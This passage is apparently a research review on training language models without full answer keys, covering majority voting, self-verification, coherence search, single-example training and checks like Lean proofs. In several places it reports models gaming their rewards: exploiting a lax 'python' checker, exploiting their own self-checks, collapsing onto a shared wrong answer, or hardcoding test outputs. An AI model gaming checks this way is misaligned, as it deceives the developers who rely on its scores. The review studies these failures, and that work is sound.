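The model first writes 32 solutions to a question, and the most common answer wins the vote. It then acts as a verifier and judges some of the solutions that gave the winning answer. If at least half of these judgements are negative, that round of training skips the question. Training rewards the verifier for accepting solutions with the most common answer and rejecting one with the least common answer. When the verifier rejects a solution, the model tries again, and training rewards it if its new answer matches the winning one.

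Pan and colleagues compared this with plain majority voting on three models, using three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Before training | Majority voting | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after checking and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

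The paper's headline gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points include the second attempt. The first answer alone gains 2.7 to 3.8 points, which is a better measure of how much the training labels improved.

With plain voting on the smallest model, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 95% to 80%. With the verifier it stayed above 90%, and the share of questions with a correct label rose from 75% to 88%. Some of that rise probably comes from discarding hard questions.

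The verifier became much better on questions that the model usually answers correctly. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the verifier's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 55.8% to 81.2%. On AIME 2024 it rose from 11.7% to 48.9%, but a verifier with that accuracy probably isn't useful. The trained model answers only 9.8% of those problems correctly at the first attempt. If the verifier's accuracy was measured on those answers, a verifier that rejected everything would have been right about 90% of the time.

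CoVerRL adds no new information about the correct answers. The verifier learns from the same votes as the solver, although it may make better use of the model's existing knowledge by drawing on the reasoning as well as the answer counts. On a hard question where the correct answer is the least common, training on the vote would even push the verifier towards rejecting it. CoVerRL therefore seems to slow the accumulation of shared mistakes without removing its cause.

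### Rewards from a second model and from the shape of reasoning

A second model can supply information that the first lacks. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) had one model write a response and used another to calculate the probability of each token. Tokens with a higher probability earned a higher reward. This works for open-ended requests, where responses have no final answers to count.

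The trained models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the scorer was a larger Gemma model. Two other language models compared responses from before and after training. The trained models won 52.5% to 71.4% of these comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. One of them won 44% of its comparisons with a model trained on human-style preference data, so it lost more often than it won, although the paper describes it as matching that model.

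Tests with different scorers help separate the sources of the gain. Qwen2.5-0.5B won 55.8% of comparisons with its original version when the scorer was a network with random weights, 63.0% when it scored its own responses, and 70.0% with the best scorer from another family. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement, so most of the gain was available without a second model, and using the best one added about seven points.

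Those seven points probably reflect added information, but it comes from a model its developers had already trained to follow instructions. The method is close to imitating that model. It also has the weakness of other confidence rewards, since predictable text isn't necessarily correct or useful. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse but didn't test long training runs, in which the model being trained might start to copy the scorer's style or produce monotonous text.

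The added information in *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an assumption about what good reasoning looks like. The method groups similar reasoning steps and draws a network of the transitions between groups. The reward is ½C + 1/(1 + L), where C measures how closely neighbouring groups connect with one another and L is the average number of transitions from one group to another. Earlier studies had found that networks with high C and low L tend to accompany correct answers.

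Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on old AIME problems and averaged its results on four mathematics tests. The average was 64.5% before training, 72.2% with the new reward, 71.1% with majority voting and 71.7% with correct answers. Three very different rewards gave similar results, so it is doubtful that the shape of the reasoning caused the improvement. The training may have brought out an ability the model already had, as with other Qwen models. A random reward would have been a useful comparison. A model could also learn to produce well-connected reasoning that leads to wrong answers, because the new reward doesn't depend on the answer.

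### Searching for labels that fit together

Majority voting looks at one question at a time. A model may also have learned how questions relate, so the answer to one can help with another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025) describes a way to use these relationships, called internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of labels that make sense together, then trains the model on them.

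The method gives each set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum of log-probabilities of the labels) − number of contradictions

The method computes the log-probability of each label by giving the model the other labelled examples in its prompt and having it predict the missing label. If the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, each is easy to predict from the rest. The second term penalises contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled true. Without it, the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label. α sets the balance between the two terms.

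Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few examples at random, usually eight, and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, favouring those with a logical connection to examples it has already labelled.
3. It gives this example the label that the model finds most likely in view of all the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
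5. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, which helps it escape a poor early choice, but does so less and less often as the search goes on.

The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 5 and can return to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. Accuracy fell only moderately even when all eight starting labels were wrong.

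One of the paper's examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. Labelling them false, true, false, true is consistent and fits the usual meaning of "harmless". The opposite labels are also consistent. The first set is chosen only because the model learned in pretraining what "harmless" means.

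### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the labels they found and compared them with the same models trained on other labels. The 8-billion-parameter model checked arithmetic solutions, and the 70-billion-parameter model did the other tasks.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | Coherence search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this arithmetic solution right? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
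| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The search did nearly as well as correct labels on three tasks and beat human labels on the fourth. The last comparison favours the search somewhat, because only one person labelled each training example, while four people voted on each test label. On the blog posts, five people recruited for the study were right about 60% of the time, so the model already recognised patterns that people miss.

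The labels also worked better in prompts than equally accurate labels with random errors, whereas Burns and colleagues found that random errors do less harm. In these prompts, though, the labels mainly show the model which of its existing ideas to use, and a few consistent mistakes may obscure that idea less than mistakes scattered at random.

In the largest test, Wen and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet before any post-training. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with a version of the search adapted to long texts, trained a reward model on those labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on production-grade human labels. The two assistants had similar average scores. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect that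 the human labels were better. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison depends on how that model rates responses.

People still influenced the results by choosing the examples, describing each task and supplying the rule about contradictions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls such methods semi-supervised when one considers the whole training process. It explains them as a preference for behaviour that is jointly likely under a pretrained model, and argues that no other available starting point gives a better worst-case guarantee. On this account, the information still comes from pretraining, and the most coherent labels aren't guaranteed to be true.

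Wen and colleagues accepted this limit and built a task that the method was bound to fail. They labeled the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of each pair, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The search did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. They also couldn't rule out that Llama's pretraining data contained the public test questions, though they were certain that Claude's did not contain the data used to train the assistant.

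### When truth is not the most obvious pattern

The poem task failed because the model didn't know the rule. A more troubling failure would occur when the model knows the truth but another pattern fits the examples more easily. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) created these conditions with Llama 3.1 models.

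They tested a substitute that needs less compute, rather than the coherence search itself. The substitute labels examples, puts those labels in the prompt, labels the examples again and repeats. An earlier study had found that its labels were about as accurate as those from the coherence search. They also tested simple classifiers that look for a true–false direction in the model's internal activity, some trained without labels and some trained with labels for an easy task.

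When a prompt included a character who agreed with one of two arithmetic solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Features that were more salient to the model interfered more.

The failure was clearer on statements by politicians. The task was to label each statement true or false, but nearly all methods, including the repeated labelling, sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Labels based on politics can be perfectly consistent with one another, so checking for coherence would not reveal the mistake. On another dataset, most methods, though not the repeated labelling, labelled comments by whether they were toxic instead of whether they were sexually explicit.

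The methods also performed poorly with uneven data, when they had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on commands that were all safe, or 99% of which were safe. The score was how often a method ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. No method that relied on those training examples exceeded 0.75. A classifier trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

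The third test mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer. Some methods marked the arithmetic well, but every method's confidence was about as high for the opinions as for the arithmetic. A developer therefore couldn't have used confidence to find the questions the model was unable to answer.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining many classifiers, and adding correct labels for an easy task to the unlabelled data for the hard one. Both sometimes helped, but neither reliably. They didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, which might do better, and some of their mixtures are artificial. Their main warning is that a developer who uses any such method to catch malicious commands that people can't recognise has no labelled examples to test it on, so it could fail without anyone noticing.

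## Experiments with few labels, and what the starting model contributes

A developer without a full answer key can usually afford a few good labels. At the earlier estimate of $333 each, eight would cost about $2,700. If eight labels greatly improve a model, most of the knowledge must have come from earlier training.

### One problem and its answer

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem, and the model generated eight responses to each copy. Training on one geometry problem raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems.

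Another problem that worked about as well was to calculate how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts, so an answer key with 12.7 would add only about 0.8 bits of information. The actual key had 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Wang and colleagues replaced it with other answers to see how much the key mattered.

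| What the model trained on | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 36.0% |
| The sail problem with its original answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| The correct answer, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| A large wrong number the model never guesses | 64.4% |
| No answer, only a bonus for varied responses | 63.4% |

The bonus for varied responses is a common addition to GRPO that rewards the model for spreading its probability over more options. It raised the score by 27.4 points without any answer. It also explains the result with the unguessable number, because the checker rejected every response, so only the bonus could change the model. Training with the correct answer raised the score by about ten points more than the bonus alone did. The answer 4 did more harm than the unguessable number because the model could earn rewards by answering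 4.

Some of the improvement came from answering in the expected format. In one example from before training, the model repeated the word "Highlight" and never reached an answer. Wang and colleagues say that correcting such failures may account for most of the gain from training on some of their problems, and a similarly large part of the gain from training on all 1,209. They found a clear improvement beyond this from training on the sail problem.

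The gains were much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the sail problem raised its score from 40.8% to 45.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%.

These experiments also used more answers than the one in the training set. To rank the problems, the researchers trained the model on all 1,209 with their answers and measured how much its accuracy on each one varied. The ranking wasn't essential, since two problems near the bottom still raised the MATH-500 score above 71%. But the researchers also saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version that scored best on the tests, which a developer couldn't do without the test answers.

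*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several disciplines worked even better. One problem can't teach a model three sciences, so these gains probably also come from abilities it already had.

### Eight questions in three subjects

In April 2026, Rahman and colleagues compared training with few labels, wrong labels and no labels under one experimental design. They used general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math models with an extra trillion tokens of mathematical pretraining, and Llama models that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The training problems covered mathematics, science and two kinds of graph puzzle that a program generates along with their answers. The smaller models failed every graph puzzle in 16 attempts,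 so the researchers trained only the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on those puzzles.

The researchers picked eight questions at random, spread across levels of difficulty, from those that each model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. They needed an answer to every candidate question to mark those attempts, so a developer using this procedure would still have to label all the candidates.

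Each model trained for 496 updates. The table gives each model's gain on MATH-500 up to the point where its average training reward first reached 99% of its highest value. It includes models that trained on other subjects.

| Model | Subject of the eight questions | Updates until reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | 29.7 |
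| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | 21.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | 10.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | 7.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph puzzles | 29 | 9.1 |

Eight science questions improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's mathematics almost as much as eight mathematics questions did, so most of the gain can't have come from the mathematics in the training questions. Sharpening explains much of it, because the share of MATH-500 problems that the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts rose by only 2.6 points. But on the harder AIME 2024, that share rose by 16.7 points, or about five problems.

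Training the Qwen models on 2,048 mathematics questions helped little more than training them on eight. Llama needed at least 512 questions for what Rahman and colleagues consider meaningful improvement. When trained on only eight, it learned the answers within 55 updates, after which its MATH-500 score fell slightly.

Wang and colleagues found that scores kept rising long after the model mastered its one problem. With the geometry problem, the average over six tests rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Rahman and colleagues found that the same model gained only another 1.5 points on MATH-500 after its reward levelled off. The difference may come from Wang and colleagues' much longer training or from their bonus for varied responses, which Rahman and colleagues didn't use. Without the bonus, Wang and colleagues' model also improved little after about step 150.

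### Wrong keys and missing keys

Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answers to a varying share of 2,048 training questions with wrong ones. For each of these questions, they sampled 96 responses from the model and used its most common wrong answer as the key. With up to 30% of the keys wrong, most models scored close to those trained on correct keys. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong, but did worse on graph puzzles once 50% were wrong, as the Llama models did overall.

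Llama's training rewards in mathematics were nearly the same no matter how many answer keys were wrong. It learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones, which suggests that it was memorising the answers.

Without an answer key, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made lasting gains with majority voting, in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science for a while, then began giving the same answer to different questions. Asked how much sugar to dissolve to make a solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. All its responses agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward. Rewarding self-certainty made every model collapse, although He and colleagues had found it the most stable of the intrinsic rewards.

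### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

Llama's responses to the training questions were more varied than Qwen's, so trying too few approaches wasn't the cause of its poor results. Rahman and colleagues measured variety by having GPT-4o group responses that used the same method.

They then had another OpenAI model, o3, judge whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer. A response scored 1 if its reasoning led to the answer, 0.5 if the argument had serious gaps and 0 if it didn't support the answer. A wrong answer could still score 1 if it followed from the reasoning. In mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct responses scored 1. The researchers conclude that Llama was memorising answers and attaching them to reasoning that didn't justify them.

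The evidence is weaker in the other subjects. In science, all the models usually gave reasoning that supported their answers, and on graph puzzles, Llama and Qwen did so about equally often. To distinguish the models there, Rahman and colleagues counted the variety of methods only among well-supported responses. The model that improved most scored highest on this measure in every subject, but each subject had only two or three models to compare, and the simpler measures had already failed to distinguish them.

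The judge may also be unreliable. Rahman and colleagues compared o3's marks with those of two other models on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was fairly good, at 0.75 and 0.65, but the check covered only 16 responses, all from a Qwen model, so it provides little evidence about how well o3 judged Llama's reasoning.

### Preparing Llama before reinforcement learning

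If poor reasoning caused Llama's failure, teaching it to reason first should help. Rahman and colleagues tested this on the base version of Llama3.2-3B. They pretrained one copy further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then trained versions of both copies to imitate solutions to the same 43,500 mathematics questions. Some versions learned from full reasoning traces, and others from only the final written solutions. Finally, they trained each version by reinforcement learning with eight questions, with majority voting, or with 70% of the answer keys wrong.

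| Preparation | Eight questions | Majority voting | 70% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own instruction training | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Final solutions | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | Modest gain | No gain |
| Mathematical text, then final solutions | No gain | No gain | Modest gain |
| Mathematical text, then reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

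The version trained on both mathematical text and reasoning traces also did best on a separate set of science questions. Its reasoning supported its answers more often than any other version's did. Comparing versions of Llama gives better evidence for the proposed cause than comparing Llama with Qwen, since those two models differ in many other ways. It still doesn't isolate the cause, because the traces taught Llama problem-solving methods as well as how to connect reasoning with an answer.

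The instruction-trained Llama gained 10.8 points from eight questions in the earlier experiment, but gained nothing here. The limit on response length was four times higher in this experiment, so some of the earlier gain may have come from learning to finish within the shorter limit.

These results also depend on many more good labels than the eight used in the final stage. The researchers kept only traces that ended in a correct answer, so Llama had already learned from 43,500 verified solutions before that stage began. A developer working in a field where nobody can verify solutions would have to use traces from another field and hope that the reasoning carried over.

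### Why two experiments with wrong keys disagree

Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen tolerated a 70% error rate in mathematics answer keys, while Zhu and Kang found no safe error rate. Both studies used the model's own mistakes as the wrong answers, but they selected them differently.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts and makes its most common mistake in 10%. Rahman and colleagues could use that mistake as the answer key, so that training would reward about one response in ten. Zhu and Kang would have excluded this question, because they used only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong. If the key were instead a wrong answer that the model gave in 40% of attempts, then under Rad and colleagues' equation, training would move the model towards that answer about four times as fast as towards one it gave in 10%.

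The rewards during training support this explanation. Zhu and Kang's model earned more reward from wrong keys than from correct ones, while Rahman and colleagues' models generally earned less as the share of wrong keys rose. The experiment with the sail problem also supports it, since the wrong answer that the model could guess did more harm than the one it couldn't.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
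|---|---|---|
| Models trained on wrong mathematics keys | Several Qwen and Llama models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Wrong answer in the key | The model's most common mistake | The model's most common answer, when wrong |
| Check that the answer was wrong | Comparison with the original key | Further checks by GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | Small | None |

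Zhu and Kang's higher learning rate and lack of a penalty would also let wrong keys change the model more. Rahman and colleagues didn't recheck their wrong answers, so some may have been right. Such errors are probably less common than in the data Zhu and Kang corrected, where the method of choosing questions favoured those with faulty keys.

The two teams also measured harm against different baselines. Zhu and Kang compared each model with one trained on correct keys. Rahman and colleagues compared the Qwen models with their own starting scores, and claim that they still improved with 70% wrong keys. A model that would gain 30 points on MATH-500 from correct keys could gain only 23 when some keys are wrong and still count as improved. Rahman and colleagues also didn't train a model only to use the right answer format, so they can't tell how much of such a gain required any correct keys.

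Both results are therefore plausible, since a Qwen model can improve despite many wrong answer keys and still do worse than it would have with correct ones. Random errors are easier to handle. Cai and colleagues made a checker randomly reject 20% of right responses and accept 10% of wrong ones. With their corrections for these errors, Qwen and Llama models scored close to models trained without errors when given eight attempts at each question.

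Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Zhu and Kang's experiment with human mistakes in database queries used models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, and correcting the answer keys improved all of them, so faulty keys evidently harm large models too. But every model in that experiment trained on about 600 questions, so the results don't show whether a large model would need fewer.

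### Choosing which questions to label

A developer who can pay for only a few labels has to choose the questions before seeing the answers. According to *DE-Venus* (2026), the most direct method is to keep questions that the model solves some of the time, but identifying them requires the answers. Wang and colleagues' ranking also requires the answers, and it brought only a small benefit. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 16 highest-ranked problems gave an average score of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 chosen at random.

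The usual alternative is to label the questions on which the model is least certain. *Learn More with Less* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that such methods did no better than random choice for RLVR. One likely reason is that uncertainty doesn't show whether any of the model's answers are right. If its responses split evenly between two answers, one may be right or both may be wrong. A correct label gives GRPO something to reward only if the model sometimes gives that answer.

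Yi and colleagues instead select questions by how consistently the model's own uncertainty matches an objective measure. They report that training on 30% of the dataset matched the results of training on all of it. If that holds elsewhere, a developer could avoid paying for 70% of the labels, though this is a much smaller reduction than cutting the dataset to one or eight questions. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) proposes selecting questions using the model's internal activity while it writes a single response, which requires neither labels nor a trial training run.

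The developer can also keep training on the questions that nobody labels. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) cites evidence that, on a limited budget, this works much better than training on the labelled questions alone. It criticises earlier work for choosing at random which questions to label. If the model's majority vote supplies the other labels and is right on 75% of questions, three-quarters of randomly bought labels would only confirm the vote. At $333 a label, each corrected mistake would cost about $1,300.

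Labeling only the questions on which the vote is wrong would cost less, but the developer doesn't know which those are. Disagreement among responses helps to find some of them, but it misses questions on which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, where an expert's answer would change the training most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes buying labels during training instead of choosing all the questions to label at the start, so the choice can change as the model does.

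## Checks that need no answer key

An expert's label can correct a mistake that a model keeps repeating, and so can a check on the answer itself, even if nobody knows the right answer in advance. Some checks are programs that are almost never wrong about what they test. Others are models that judge responses, and a model in training can learn to fool them.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

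He and colleagues give the example of finding an antiderivative, a function whose slope at every point equals a given function. Finding one may take many attempts, but testing a proposed answer takes only arithmetic.

Suppose a model is asked for an antiderivative of x cos x and proposes x sin x + cos x. Its slope at x = 1 should equal cos 1, or about 0.540 with angles in radians. The checker calculates the proposed function at 0.99 and 1.01, getting 1.3764 and 1.3872. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives a slope of 0.540, so the proposal passes. If the model had proposed x sin x − cos x, the slope would have been about 2.22. At x = 0, however, both proposals have the correct slope of 0, so the checker should sample several random points. A wrong formula is very unlikely to pass at all of them by chance, although passing isn't a proof.

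This checker needs no answer key because the question defines what counts as a right answer. But it can't help the model find one, and if every proposal in a group fails, the model still learns nothing from that group under GRPO. The method is also less useful when checking takes nearly as much work as solving. A doctor reviewing a colleague's diagnosis, for example, may have to examine the patient again.

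### Puzzles that a program can answer

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which a model wrote its own programming puzzles and learned to solve them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might add up the squares of the numbers in a list, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 14. The model proposes the program and the input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output.

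The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several examples. Python checks the result each time. If the task is to find an input that gives 14, [3, 2, 1] is as good as [1, 2, 3], because Python runs the program on whatever input the model proposes.

The model also earns a reward for writing useful puzzles. This reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none succeed. A puzzle that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This favours puzzles that the model can solve but usually doesn't.

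People supplied no questions or answers for this training, but they did supply a pretrained model, the instructions, the three kinds of task and one starting program, which returns its input unchanged. The table compares the results with those of the best of the paper's models that started from the same pretrained model and trained on problems people had collected. The scores are averages over coding and mathematics tests.

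| Starting model | Before training | Trained on collected problems | Trained on its own puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2% | 44.3% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 20.5% | 19.2% |

Zhao and colleagues report that their model beat the previous best by 1.8 points (50.4% to 48.6%), but the two models were trained from different starting models. When both methods started from the general Qwen model, training on collected problems scored 1.8 points higher. The experiment is good evidence that training on self-written puzzles can work about as well as training on thousands of collected ones, but not that it works better.

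It is less clear what the model learned. The Coder version's mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the model had trained only on programs. Some of this gain may come from ability the model already had, since Qwen models also improve with meaningless rewards. The mathematics average also includes three tests with only 30 or 40 problems each.

### What incomplete tests miss

When the model predicts a program's output, running the program in Python gives the correct answer by definition. Checking a program that the model wrote is harder, because a program can fit every example and still be wrong. For instance, if the test inputs are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 2], the model could pass by writing a program that just stores the answers 14 and 8. Zhao and colleagues discourage this by showing the model half of the examples and testing its program on the rest.

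Ordinary software has no program that defines the right behaviour, so someone has to write the tests, and those tests may be as incomplete as some in SWE-bench. Simulators have the same weakness. A simulator could test a bridge design under the loads an engineer included, but not under an earthquake the engineer left out.

He and colleagues argue that such checks keep working as models improve, because a compiler doesn't become less reliable when programs get more sophisticated. This is true of the compiler's rules, but a better model may find more ways to pass an incomplete test. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with a checker that accepted any response containing "python" ended up giving almost no correct answers.

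Zhao and colleagues also report that their Llama model occasionally wrote worrying statements in its reasoning, which a comparison of outputs can't penalise.

### Formal proofs

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, a system they built at Google DeepMind, in the *Nature* paper *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software verifies every logical step.

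At each point in a proof, a network with 3 billion parameters generates possible next steps and estimates how much of the proof remains. A search program tries the most promising steps in Lean. Each step lowers the score by one point until the proof is complete, which encourages short proofs.

People supplied much of the training material. The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The researchers also collected about a million problems in ordinary language, and another model translated them into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement without anyone having to supply a proof.

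Many translations may have been inaccurate, but they could still be useful for training. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that 2ⁿ is greater than n² for every whole number n above 4, and the translation leaves out "above 4". The new statement is false, because 2³ is 8 and 3² is 9. AlphaProof can learn from disproving it, and Lean will correctly accept the disproof.

The same mistake would matter to someone who wanted the original problem solved. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what a person meant. If a translation accidentally required a number to be both even and odd, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about that number, because no such number exists. Published test sets can contain mistakes too, and Hubert and colleagues used a corrected version of miniF2F, a public collection of formal competition problems. So someone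 who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to read the statement, but they don't have to check the proof.

### What AlphaProof achieved

The main training used about as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. With a fairly short search, the finished system solved about 30% of past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with much longer searches. The starting version had only imitated human proofs, so training on Lean's checks took the system well beyond what it had learned from those examples.

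For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated simpler or more general variants and trained on those, which gave it something to learn from even when every attempt at the original problem failed. On past IMO problems and university competition problems, this training raised the share solved by 15 percentage points over a search of 12 chip-hours per problem, but it could take hundreds of chip-days per problem.

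At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to four out of six, equivalent to a silver medal (Google DeepMind, 2024). The computation took days, far longer than human contestants get. These results are self-reported, but anyone who has a Lean proof can rerun the check, so readers don't have to rely on the company's marking.

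### Teaching a model to mark written proofs

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't verify. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe a model they trained to mark such proofs. They are not the team that wrote *Spurious Rewards*.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to predict those scores. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's, so it received a reward of 0.5 for predicting 0.5 on a proof with a fatal flaw.

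The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while criticising an error that wasn't there. Mathematicians therefore scored some of the verifier's criticisms too, and the researchers trained a second marker to judge whether a criticism was justified. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the second marker's score, so an invented error could reduce it to zero. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the researchers measured this with the same second marker.

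The researchers next trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. If the model wrote a worthless proof, it earned 0.24 for admitting this and describing the flaw accurately, but nothing for claiming the proof was perfect.

As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the second marker review its criticisms. If enough criticisms held up, the proof received the lowest score they supported. If the verifier found no valid fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded uncertain cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and DeepSeek says the resulting scores agreed well with experts' judgments.

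Repeated checking works well if each check has an independent chance of finding the mistake. Suppose a verifier detects a subtle error in only 5% of checks. The chance that it misses the error in all 64 checks is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. But if the verifier hasn't learned to recognize a type of error, it may accept a step containing it every time. The proof writer started from the same trained model as the verifier, so it may make the errors that the verifier can't recognize.

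### Competition results and research mathematics

DeepSeek reports that its model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, which makes these results more convincing than the company's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems. DeepSeek's own verifier, which the model was trained to satisfy, marked the proofs in that comparison.

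The competition results also required much more computation than a single attempt. The system began with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Solutions to these competitions were public before DeepSeek released its report in November 2025, so the model may have seen some of them.

Formal checking could be more valuable in research, where nobody knows the solution yet, than on competition problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) surveys the use of language models in research-level formal mathematics. It lists FlowBalance, a September 2026 preprint about training a model using a verifier's verdict on the model's finished reasoning.

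### When a model checks its own answers

He and colleagues tested in a controlled experiment whether easy checking prevents the collapse seen with intrinsic rewards. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 7 and 9 and a target of 59, one solution is 7 × 9 − 4. They trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000.

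In the main condition, the researchers asked the model itself whether its expression followed the rules and reached the target, and used its verdict as the reward, although a program could have checked the arithmetic. This worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

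An instruction-trained version of the smaller model began above 60% accuracy and finished above 80%. It learned with either of two checking prompts, while the base version learned with only one. The method therefore depends on how well the model follows checking instructions.

He and colleagues call the evidence for external rewards "preliminary", and this experiment gives their claim only weak support. The reward came from the model being trained, so it lacked the independence that they consider the main advantage of a compiler or a proof assistant. The experiment covered one toy task and two model sizes from one family. The intrinsic reward used for comparison was one they had already found less stable than majority voting. The experiment does suggest that a model can learn from its own checking when a task is very easy to check.

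### A rising score with falling accuracy

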